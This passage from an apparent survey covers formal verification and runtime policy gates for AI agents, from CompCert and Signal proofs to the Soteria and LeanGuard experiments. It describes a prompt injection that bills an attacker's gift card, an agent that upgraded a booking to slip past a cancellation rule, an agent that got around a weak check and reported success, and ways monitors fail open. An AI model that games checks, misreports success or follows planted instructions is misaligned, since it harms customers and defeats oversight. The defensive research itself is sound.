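| refund := fare − fee | r1 := r1 − r2 | r3 := r1 − r2 |
| total := refund + tax | r1 := r1 + r3 | r1 := r3 + r3 |

The validator works backwards from the end, where r1 must hold the total. In the correct allocation, r1 must therefore hold the refund and r3 the tax before the second line. Before the first line, r1 must hold the fare, r2 the fee and r3 the tax. The values arrive in those registers, so the validator accepts the allocation.

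In the faulty allocation, r3 would have to hold both the refund and the tax before the second line. The first line overwrites the tax with the refund, so the validator rejects the code. With a fare of 300, a fee of 50 and a tax of 40, the program would have paid 500 instead of 290.

The validator checks the registers without information about how the allocator chose them. An overseer can similarly pass a language model's plans through a small wrapper that releases a plan only if a checker that has been proved correct accepts its certificate. Leroy's argument applies without change, so the wrapper never releases a plan that breaks the encoded specification, whatever the model and the solver do.

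Developers can also change the untrusted part without redoing any proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, call such components oracles and report that two extended versions of CompCert have added more of them. An overseer could likewise replace one model with another. But a plan can pass the checker and still serve the customer badly, just as an allocation can pass the validator and still produce slow code.

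### What testing found in verified software

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared their output. Csmith avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined, so a difference in output meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

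Yang and colleagues found six similar wrong-code bugs in an early release of CompCert. One made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. All six were in the front end, the unproved part that turned C source text into the first formal language. Yang and colleagues also found that CompCert could produce instructions containing a number too large for the space the processor allows. The proof was sound, but the formal model of the processor omitted this limit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected those instructions.

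Leroy then extended the proof to cover the part of the front end where the six bugs had been. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert's development version of early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code and had bugs in its middle stages, which CompCert's developers had proved correct in their own compiler. Random testing can miss rare errors, but the same tests found many errors in the other compilers.

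*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, found a similar pattern in three larger systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers cooperate to store data or keep a service running. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

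Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's layer, for example, relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but real networks sometimes deliver duplicates. Verdi could lose data if the computer crashed while saving a snapshot.

The other five bugs were in specifications and verification tools. IronFleet's specification did not require that each client request take effect exactly once, so a version without that property could also have passed verification. A specification for an agent that issues refunds could easily omit the same requirement. One of the tool bugs could cause an incorrect program to be marked as verified if the prover crashed.

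Proof worked where the developers applied it, and the remaining failures were at the boundaries between the verified code and the rest of the system. An agent has far more of these boundaries than a compiler does, because each tool it can call needs connecting code and a contract that specifies what the tool does.

### What CompCert still trusts

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, sorts the trusted base into formal models of parts of the system, parts that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists examples of each for CompCert. The formal definition of C is a model that could be wrong, and the code that expands certain shorthand instructions into real ones has no proof. CompCert's conventions for passing values between functions must also match those of the compiler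 that built the system's libraries.

Rocq's extractor translates CompCert's proved code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and a normal compiler then compiles the result. Monniaux and Boulmé, who examine the proof tools in detail, know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code. But they say CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses the extractor, so the extractor has had little testing. They also think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit a bug in Rocq's kernel. That gives little assurance to an overseer whose model may look for such bugs.

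The most direct lesson for agents concerns axioms, which are statements that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Rocq lets a developer declare that an outside function exists, and then add an axiom about what it does. If the axiom is that the function returns at least 3, but the real function returns 0, the running program can do things that were proved impossible. Monniaux and Boulmé think such axioms defeat the purpose of verified software, and they found none in CompCert's source code. CompCert lets oracles return anything, and checks whatever the proof depends on.

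A tool contract in an agent's world model, such as the guarantee that no money has moved if the refund tool returns an error, is this kind of axiom. If the agent looked up the payment instead, as CompCert's example would suggest, it would have to trust the lookup tool, because a program can check a register allocation by itself but needs another system to report the state of a bank account. This is still an improvement if the lookup is more reliable than the error message.

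Even declaring an outside function without describing its behavior can make a proof wrong about the running program. In another of their examples, a Rocq program calls the same function twice with the same argument and compares the results. Rocq can prove them equal, because a mathematical function always gives the same value for the same input. The real function returns a counter that goes up with each call, so the running program finds them unequal. An encoding that represents "look up booking RES123" as a mathematical function has the same flaw, because the solver will prove that two lookups agree even if the customer boards a flight between them. The translator has to represent the result of each call separately, so that the results can differ.

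Despite this, CompCert is used in critical systems. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in a control platform for nuclear plants. The platform's developers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that have no proof. An overseer could likewise confine an agent to tools with well-tested contracts, but the agent would then have to refuse more requests.

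### Proofs written by AI agents

CompCert's developers wrote their theorems by hand and knew what each was supposed to mean. In 2026, Wang and colleagues had AI agents translate the proved core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, which took one expert and many agents working in parallel about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later.

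Other agents then compared the translation with the original and found 1,091 theorem statements that had become "True". Anyone can prove "True", so Lean's kernel would have accepted a proof of every one, and the project had already compiled without errors. Wang and colleagues completed 11 broad rounds of review and repair. The finished port has 4,908 proved statements, but no formal proof links it to the Rocq original, so the evidence that the two match comes from those reviews and extensive tests. In one set of tests, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared.

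*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. A routine for deriving encryption keys contained a transposition but passed every proof obligation. An encoder was correct for only one of the parameter sets it was meant to support. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

Once the theorem was right, though, it constrained an untrusted model well. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the Lean compiler produce faster programs, on condition that the main theorem and its assumptions stayed the same. On one set of tests, the researchers measured that programs compiled with the model's best version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert, although part of the difference was there before the model started. The model could rewrite much of the compiler because Lean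 checked the proof, so nobody had to read the changes to judge whether they were safe.

### Signal's code, checked as machine instructions

Most proofs about software concern the source code, so the compiler still has to be trusted. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) had agents prove properties of 16,700 lines of cryptographic Rust code, using a tool that translates the code into Lean. These proofs don't rule out mistakes in the translation or in the Rust compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for automatically generated C code. The verifier depends on the Clang compiler being correct, and its developers plan to reconsider CompCert as a way to remove that dependence.

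Google DeepMind avoided having to trust the compiler by checking its output. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to machine instructions. The system, AlphaProof Code, has a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of most phone processors. The researchers compiled Signal's code with the standard Rust compiler, and the agents wrote Lean proofs about the resulting executable. If the compiler had introduced a flaw that broke one of the specified properties, the proof would have failed.

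The description of the processor now replaces the compiler and the definition of Rust in the trusted base. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of about 6.5 million lines that rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, or roughly 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. The specifications cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the method for changing keys during it. They require, for example, that messages already sent stay secret if a key leaks later, and that a conversation become secure again after an attacker temporarily breaks into a device.

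According to a DeepMind announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), models helped write the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then marked about 1% of the code for people to check again. If that means 1% of the proof, it is still about 65,000 lines. Because the agents chose those lines, the marking helps reviewers but does not show that the rest matches what people intended.

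In a better test, the team put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into a copy of the code. AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure in both cases, according to the news site VPNLab in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Both altered versions would have satisfied a specification that had been reduced to "True". An airline could test its own rules the same way, by writing out the plans that led to past complaints and checking whether the solver rejects them. Such a test can show only that the rules catch known mistakes.

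The proof covers a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports. VPNLab adds that the proof leaves out group chats, the phone apps and key generation, and assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. It also does not cover what an attacker could learn from the program's timing or power use.

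An agent's overseer can apply the same principle with little effort by having the solver check the exact tool calls and conditions that the surrounding program will execute. The Signal project took four weeks and a great deal of computing, which is reasonable for code that protects a vast number of conversations, but an agent may use a plan only once. Proofs that take this much work therefore have to cover the parts that stay the same, such as the checker, the translator and the policy gate.

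### What an agent's request lacks

In the talk *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) called compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is that the compiled program should behave as the source program prescribes, and this one sentence covers every program. It can be this short because formal definitions of the source and target languages supply the detail. Those definitions were hard to write, even with a published standard to work from. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS in an interview that one of the first challenges was to define a realistic meaning for C.

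A passenger's message, such as "cancel my trip, I'm ill", can't serve as the source program *S*. The plan is formal but the message isn't, so no theorem can establish that the plan preserves the message's meaning. The overseer can only check the plan against a list of rules, as proof-carrying code did for machine code. This gives a weaker guarantee than a correct compiler, which preserves every requirement that the source program meets, including those nobody has thought of. If a source program cancels one seat, so does the compiled program, even though CompCert's theorem doesn't mention airlines. If an agent cancels the seats of all four friends on a shared booking, there is no source program to compare its plan with.

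Compilers have another advantage. Wang and colleagues' compiler theorem relates the source program to the assembly program when both run with the same external calls. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on predicting what the network or the disk will do, because both programs are exposed to the same outside events. If a payment system reports an error after moving the money, the compiled program pays the customer twice only if the source program would have done so too. A plan has no second program to be compared with, so a false contract can make the conclusion false.

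The more a rule depends on the agent's own actions, the more its guarantee resembles a verified compiler's. For example, whether an agent checks a reservation before cancelling it depends mainly on the order of its calls, which the plan determines. The guarantee is weaker for a rule that no customer ever receives two refunds, because that depends on what the bank does.

The precedent applies fully to the steps after someone has written the specification. The program that translates a flowchart into a formula has a formal source, a formal target and a fixed relation between them: every harmful run of the flowchart must be a solution of the formula. Its developers could prove this once for all flowcharts, as CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct for all C programs, or they could check each translation with a validator that has itself been proved correct. The same applies to a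 program that turns written rules into the code of a policy gate, provided the rules are already in a formal language.

Some tasks people give to agents also have a formal source. If a company asks an agent to make a database query faster, the old query defines what the new one must return, and the agent can supply a proof that the two always return the same results. The port of CompCert shows that a formal source is not always enough. Both versions were completely formal, but one was in Rocq and the other in Lean. There was no proved connection between the two systems, so Wang and colleagues had to compare the versions by review and testing.

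An ordinary request has no formal source, so someone has to write one. CompCert has a smaller version of this gap. Monniaux and Boulmé count the link between the formal definition of C and the programmer's understanding of it among the things users must trust. If a programmer misunderstands C, CompCert will faithfully translate a program that doesn't do what the programmer intended. But the programmer can at least reread the program they wrote, while the passenger who asks for a cancellation may never see the formula a model wrote for them, and might not be able to read it.

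## Experiments that verify a whole plan before it runs

LLM+P (2023), an early attempt to get reliable plans from a language model, left the planning to a classical planner. The model only translates the request into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard language for STRIPS-style problems. He et al. note that the plans are sound, but the system can describe the world only through simple facts and enforces nothing while the plan runs. The translation can still go wrong, but recent models make few mistakes on narrow tasks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals that video game testers had written informally. Every model translated more than 92% of them correctly, and the best reached 96%.

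Another approach is to let the model write the plan and then check it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared GPT-4, the only model they tested, checking its own answers with GPT-4 paired with a sound external checker. For planning, the checker was VAL, a program that replays a plan step by step. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in one attempt, 55 when it checked itself and up to 87 with VAL. When judging Blocksworld plans, it accepted 64 of 345 wrong ones. When the names of objects and actions were disguised, the figures for the three methods were 4, 0 and 10. Self-checking also lowered GPT-4's scores on arithmetic puzzles and map-colouring problems.

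Models have since become much better at checking themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told models from 2024 to check a plan action by action, testing the preconditions and writing down each new state. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL. The gap was wider on problems with up to seven blocks, where the model scored 79.5% by checking itself and 92.7% with VAL. It rarely rejected a correct plan, so most of its remaining errors came from accepting wrong plans, which is the worse mistake for an overseer.

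Models have also become better at planning. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks, some of which needed plans of hundreds of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234, whereas GPT-3.5 had solved none. But the model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, so the researchers checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed. As with LLM+P, the plan itself is the certificate, so an overseer has to trust only VAL and the PDDL description.

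### Training on a validator's verdicts

A validator can also improve a model during training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La et al., 2025) presents a training method called PDDL-INSTRUCT. The models first trained on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action was valid or invalid. They then wrote plans as chains of states and actions, the validator VAL checked each step, and the results guided further training for up to 15 rounds.

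The share of valid plans from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% in a parcel-delivery problem and from 1% to 64% in Blocksworld with disguised names. Detailed verdicts from VAL, which explained what had gone wrong, helped more than a bare "valid" or "invalid". With the bare verdicts, the model reached only 49% in the disguised version.

During the final tests, VAL scored the plans but gave the model no feedback. Training on VAL's verdicts doesn't guarantee that later plans are valid, and a model with a 94% success rate still writes six invalid plans in every hundred. Verma and colleagues suggest combining the trained model with a verifier, which should then send back fewer plans. Training could also reward a model for exploiting a bug in the validator, just as it could with a bug in Lean's kernel.

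### When a model also writes the translation

Most people don't write their requests or plans in PDDL. In two systems from 2025, a language model translates the plan and the rules it must follow into input for a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a property holds. Both systems write these properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. For example, G *p* means that *p* is always true, and F *p* means that *p* is true at some point, now or later.

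*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for everyday planning built on GPT-4. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 drafts a plan, extracts the rules from the request and translates both into the language of the model checker PRISM. The user reads each rule in English, confirms or corrects it, and sets how strict it should be. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in total.

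The user approves an English sentence, but the model checker works with a formula that may mean something else. Lee and colleagues give the example of a rule that playtime follows picking the children up from school. Its formula, G(F pickup), G(F playtime), requires both events to keep happening but doesn't require playtime to come after pickup. A plan can also pass without being checked against some rules, because the system picks which rules to check at random and is less likely to pick those with a lower strictness setting.

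Twelve people tried *VeriPlan* in full and with different features removed. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but the study didn't measure how many plans were correct. When participants couldn't correct the rules, five of the twelve gave up within two attempts because the system had mistranslated their requests.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for language models. In the paper's system, a language model turns each plan into a Kripke structure, which lists the possible states, the facts true in each state and the moves between states. The goal becomes a formula of the form F(goal), and the model checker NuSMV tests whether the plan satisfies it.

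With GPT-5 translating for NuSMV, this method judged 95.89% of plans correctly. That figure excludes the 6.87% of cases in which the translation was unusable, and counting those as failures lowers accuracy to about 89%. When GPT-5 read and judged the plans itself, it was right 99.59% of the time and took a third as long. GPT-4o did much worse, with 52% accuracy through NuSMV and 80% without it.

Ramani and colleagues still prefer model checking because a language model's own verdict has no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies only to the translation, and they found that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting the plan. Model checking helps only if the translation is more reliable than the judgement it replaces, and here GPT-5 produced both. PlanBench problems already have a more reliable formal version, in PDDL, that VAL can use directly.

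Neither system produces a certificate that a separate program can check. Users of both systems have to trust the model's translations. Users of *VeriPlan* also have to trust PRISM and the related tool Storm, and users of the other system have to trust NuSMV.

### What *Soteria* proves about a plan

In *Soteria*, the model must write its plan in a small formal language, so no model is needed to translate it. An ordinary program then converts the plan, the reviewed rules and the tool contracts into statements for Dafny to prove.

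He and colleagues call their flowcharts guarded transition systems and write Σ(*s*) for the formula that describes the agent's possible situations at stage *s*. Dafny checks three properties:

- **Tool contracts.** Every call must meet the tool's precondition. If the agent calls tool *a* with arguments *v* when guard *g* is true, Dafny has to prove Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*v*), where *P*ₐ is the precondition.
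- **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every stage and must never get stuck. So Σ(*s*) must have a solution, and Σ(*s*) must imply that at least one of the guards on the outgoing arrows is true.
- **Policy compliance.** Every run must satisfy all the rules by the time it ends.

The cancellation plan from earlier sections has one branch for bookings at most 24 hours old and another for older bookings, so it covers every case. If the second guard were "more than 48 hours", the agent would get stuck on a 30-hour-old booking, and the progress check would reject the plan. The same check catches most contradictory contracts, because no run could get past a call whose contract contradicts itself. But it doesn't apply to final stages, so it would miss a contradictory contract for the last call. No run could then reach the end, and every rule would hold there trivially.

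To check the rules, the program adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. It numbers the steps, logs the calls named in the rules, and tracks which tools' results went into each variable. The rule about flown trips requires every entry in the cancellation log to have an earlier entry in the log of flown-status checks, for the same reservation and with the result "true". The faulty plan never checks flown status, so the log of checks is empty on the path to the cancellation. Dafny reports an error, and *Soteria* reports the failed rule to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

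This bookkeeping can be less strict than the rule it represents. Another example rule requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, but the proof tracks only which tool supplied a value, not which call to that tool. Suppose a plan looks up a £100 booking and a £900 booking, then refunds £900 for the cheaper one. The check as described would pass, because the plan looked up the cheaper booking and the amount came from the lookup tool. The experiments didn't include this rule, but the example shows why the encoding belongs in the trusted base.

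To keep plans manageable, *Soteria* has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying on its contract. Plans can't contain loops, but they can include steps left to the model's judgement, such as choosing a flight, as long as the result meets a stated condition. Dafny assumes this condition holds, and *Soteria* tests it when the plan runs.

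Dafny has a ten-second limit for each stage. If it can't prove every rule after all the retries, *Soteria* goes ahead with the best partly verified plan, warns the model about the unproved rules and relies on the monitor to enforce them. Because there is no certificate to check, the trusted base also includes Dafny, its intermediate verifier Boogie and the solver Z3. The monitor gives some protection against errors in these tools because it checks each call against the record of earlier calls without using a solver.

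### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested four models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks with simulated customers, and on 43 longer file and document tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the model broke no formal rule. With *Soteria*, conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark. Without any safeguard, it ranged from 42% to 90%.

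They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table compares *Soteria* with the best of four alternatives, which were no safeguard, a second model as judge and two rule-based monitors:

| Model | Airline: best alternative / *Soteria* | Retail: best alternative / *Soteria* | Toolathlon: best alternative / *Soteria* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% / 60% | 20% / 35% | 2% / 12% |
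| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% / 62% | 39% / 46% | 2% / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% / 70% | 32% / 56% | 5% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% / 88% | 47% / 90% | 12% / 19% |

Opus had the largest gain, on the retail tasks, and this seems to come mostly from having a plan at all. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected kind of change, such as an exchange or a return, in only 57% of the tasks that required one. The plan specified which action to take and when.

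Each of these figures comes from a single attempt per task, so some of the differences may not hold up in repeated runs. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three planning retries, *Soteria* averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

On Toolathlon, *Soteria* made some agents complete fewer tasks. Without a safeguard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in eight of them. With *Soteria*, it completed eight and broke no rules. An overseer who cares about the rules would prefer the second result, despite the five fewer completed tasks.

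*Soteria* costs more in conversations because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, about four times as much as without a safeguard, and one with Opus cost 80 cents instead of 32. The Toolathlon tasks needed only one plan each, which saved the agent some wasted steps, and the cost with Opus fell from 97 cents to 43. Planning added a median delay of at most 2.7 seconds per turn with each model, and checking each call took almost no time.

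### What counts as a violation

Zero violations means that no agent broke any of the 98 formulas written for the three benchmarks. The monitor blocks calls based on those same formulas, so for most rules the result mainly confirms that the monitor worked. The main exceptions are rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, because a monitor can't enforce them by blocking calls.

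He and colleagues corrected and added formulas while auditing the results, so their definition of a violation changed after they had seen what the agents did. The formulas cover only rules about changes that appear in the record of tool calls. An agent could therefore mislead a customer without breaking any of those rules.

Some of the final formulas are still looser than the policy. The airline owes $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but one formula accepts either amount in both cases. It therefore allows a payment of $300 instead of $150 to three passengers on a delayed flight.

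In another case, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini, running without a safeguard, upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both. The benchmark gave full credit because the reservations ended up cancelled. He et al. describe the upgrade as a workaround the policy doesn't permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas appears to forbid it. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, confirmed that nobody had flown and then cancelled would satisfy all 24 formulas and pass both the plan check and the monitor.

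### Why a verified plan was not enough

To find out what each part of *Soteria* contributes, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time and ran two models on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
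| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

With verification alone, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules in ten of the 50 tasks and Gemini in 22. Gemini therefore followed the rules in 56% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had no plan or safeguard, a difference of one task. With the monitor added, both models followed the rules in 100% of tasks.

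Some violations occurred because some plans were never fully verified. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, 38 of 60 plans passed every check when the model had to write them without sub-plans, compared with 65 of 68 when it could use sub-plans. But conformance in the main comparison stayed at 80% when the researchers added sub-plans, so unverified plans probably weren't the main cause of the violations.

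The more likely cause is that the models departed from their plans, which *Soteria* shows them only as a list of remaining steps. If an agent skips the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the cancellation, names the rule it would break and lets the agent return to the plan.

*Soteria* also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. The proof would then apply to what the agent actually does, as long as the tools behave as their contracts specify. But strict mode blocks harmless calls too. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, it blocks the lookup unless the plan includes it. The experiments used the more flexible mode.

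Verifying the plans seems to have added little to success. It let GPT-5.4-mini complete one more task out of 50 and left Gemini's result unchanged, while the monitor added five tasks for GPT-5.4-mini and 12 for Gemini. The monitor may work better with a verified plan to fall back on, but the experiment didn't test this because no version combined the monitor with an unverified plan.

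## Experiments and products that check each action

A policy gate does the same job as *Soteria*'s monitor but doesn't need a plan. Much of the uncertainty that makes a plan hard to verify is gone by the time the gate checks a call. The booking has a known age, and the airline's records show whether the passenger has flown. The gate can therefore apply its rules to actual values instead of searching through everything that might happen. Its verdict can still be wrong if those values or rules are wrong.

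### Facts the model cannot supply

In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in text that an agent reads. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an agent handling a retail exchange follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output and bills the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Their gate, LeanGuard, denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account. LeanGuard ignores any claim in the planted text that the customer has already agreed. A confirmation counts only once and only for the exact action and details that the customer saw, so approval of a £100 exchange can't authorize a £900 exchange or a second £100 one.

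Gates differ in what they do when a fact is missing or the gate itself fails. Suppose the airline forbids cancelling a partly flown trip, and the record has no entry for flown status. A program that reads the gap as "not flown" would allow the cancellation. LeanGuard treats the gap as an error and denies the cancellation, as it does after any error. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) blocks a call if a required fact is missing, but lets it through if the missing fact would have triggered a prohibition. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets calls through when its own code crashes, so that bugs don't block legitimate work. That may suit an experiment, but an attacker who can make the gate crash can get any call through.

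The gate also has to check every consequential call. Guarding the refund tool achieves little if the agent can run a shell command that contacts the payment server directly. LeanGuard blocks any call whose effect it can't determine. In one set of tests, general shell commands made up almost half of the calls it blocked for this reason.

A gate can also handle the earlier case in which a refund goes through but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. LeanGuard records each call before the tool runs. If a customer may receive only one refund, LeanGuard counts the recorded call as that refund until someone finds out what happened, so it blocks the agent's retry. The disadvantage is that if the first refund failed, the customer has to wait.

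### What Lean proves about the gate

LeanGuard decides on a call in a context *c*, which consists of the call, the facts from the records and the history of earlier events. With permits *p*, requirements *r* and prohibitions *f*, its rule is:

*D*(*c*) = allow ⇔ (*p*₁(*c*) ∨ … ∨ *p*ₖ(*c*)) ∧ (*r*₁(*c*) ∧ … ∧ *r*ₘ(*c*)) ∧ ¬(*f*₁(*c*) ∨ … ∨ *f*ₙ(*c*)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

For a cancellation, a permit might allow the agent to use the cancellation tool at all. The requirements might be that the customer owns the reservation, has confirmed the cancellation and has not flown, and that the agent has already looked up the reservation. The policy language has three operators for conditions about the past, such as the last one. ONCE means that something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means that it was true at the last relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held ever since some event. Rule writers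 can limit each operator to a period of time or to events about one customer or reservation, so that looking up one reservation doesn't let the agent cancel another.

These limits are easy to get wrong in code, so Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of the policy language separately from the program that evaluates it. They wrote the definition using LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic, and proved that for every policy and context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the rule above under that definition.

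One proof is enough, and it is checked when someone builds the policy, because the theorem covers every history the gate could meet. But the theorem holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so if whoever writes the policy forgets to require confirmation, LeanGuard will correctly enforce the policy without that requirement.

Each of LeanGuard's repairs does need its own proof. When LeanGuard denies a call because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong card, a search in Lean can try up to 32 edited versions of the call. If the search succeeds, it returns one edited call and a proof that the policy allows that call in the current context. This proof is about specific values, so no general theorem could replace it. The policy's author decides which edits preserve the customer's intent. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70 more, the search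 can propose 40 instead, provided that the task allows a smaller amount.

The researchers ran the search on recorded denials after the experiments ended. It found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values, in a median of two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 directed the refund to the order's original payment method. The agents never saw the repairs, so it's unclear how much they would have helped. A repaired call would still have to pass through the gate, because the facts may have changed since the search. The proof therefore adds no safety, but it could save the agent from guessing what the gate will accept.

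### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which also supplied *Soteria*'s airline and retail tests. Without the gate, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. The count excludes missing confirmations, which the researchers could not check afterwards. With the gate, no call that the policy forbids went through. This follows from the design, since the tool runs only if the gate allows the call.

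The gate stopped 1,702 calls, many of which would have done no harm. About a third were attempts by telecom agents to use tools that belong to the customer's phone. Another 338 were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed.

When the gate gave no reason for a denial, agents completed 68.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a gate. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the rate without a gate could be due to chance. Completion fell by 7.9 percentage points on retail tasks, but small gains on airline and telecom tasks partly offset this loss in the overall figure.

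A language model also judged whether the agents had followed the written policy, including the parts that have no formal rule. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 5.6% with it, or 6.5% when the gate explained its denials. The judge was the largest of the five models tested, so it also graded its own work. An audit of the 88 conversations it flagged when the gate gave explanations found several causes. Some flags were the judge's mistakes, such as its objections to 18 roaming activations that the gate had allowed because the records showed the customer was abroad. Others involved rules missing from the formal policy, such as when an agent may transfer a customer to a human.

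A third group of flagged conversations is a more serious problem for the theorem. During the tests, a separate model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, for example by leaving out the customer's payment limit. The theorem assumes that this evidence is correct, so it doesn't protect against such errors. A real confirmation screen, with a button for the customer to press, should be more reliable.

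The cost was much higher in a second benchmark, DTap, which tests whether attackers can turn agents against their users. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction comes in the request itself, and in an indirect attack it comes in something the agent reads. The researchers let the agents read the customer's records and public data but gave them no permission to change anything. The table shows how often agents completed ordinary tasks and how often direct attacks succeeded:

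| Area | Ordinary tasks: no gate / LeanGuard | Direct attacks: no gate / LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% / 75.3% | 55.1% / 2.4% |
| Travel | 66.6% / 0.0% | 64.3% / 0.0% |
| Customer service | 71.1% / 29.0% | 72.4% / 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% / 0.3% | 53.8% / 14.2% |
| Finance | 86.7% / 0.0% | 35.6% / 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% / 0.0% | 55.0% / 0.0% |
| Files and commands | 22.2% / 3.0% | Not tested |
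| All | 53.1% / 12.5% | 57.9% / 5.9% |

The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The finance agent couldn't trade shares at all, so the zeros for finance are weak evidence of how a gate would perform if it had to allow honest trades and block dishonest ones. The success rate on ordinary telecom tasks didn't fall because those tasks rarely require changes. About half of the ordinary tasks that failed because of the gate were medical cases in which it stopped the agent from registering the patient, which made the later steps impossible.

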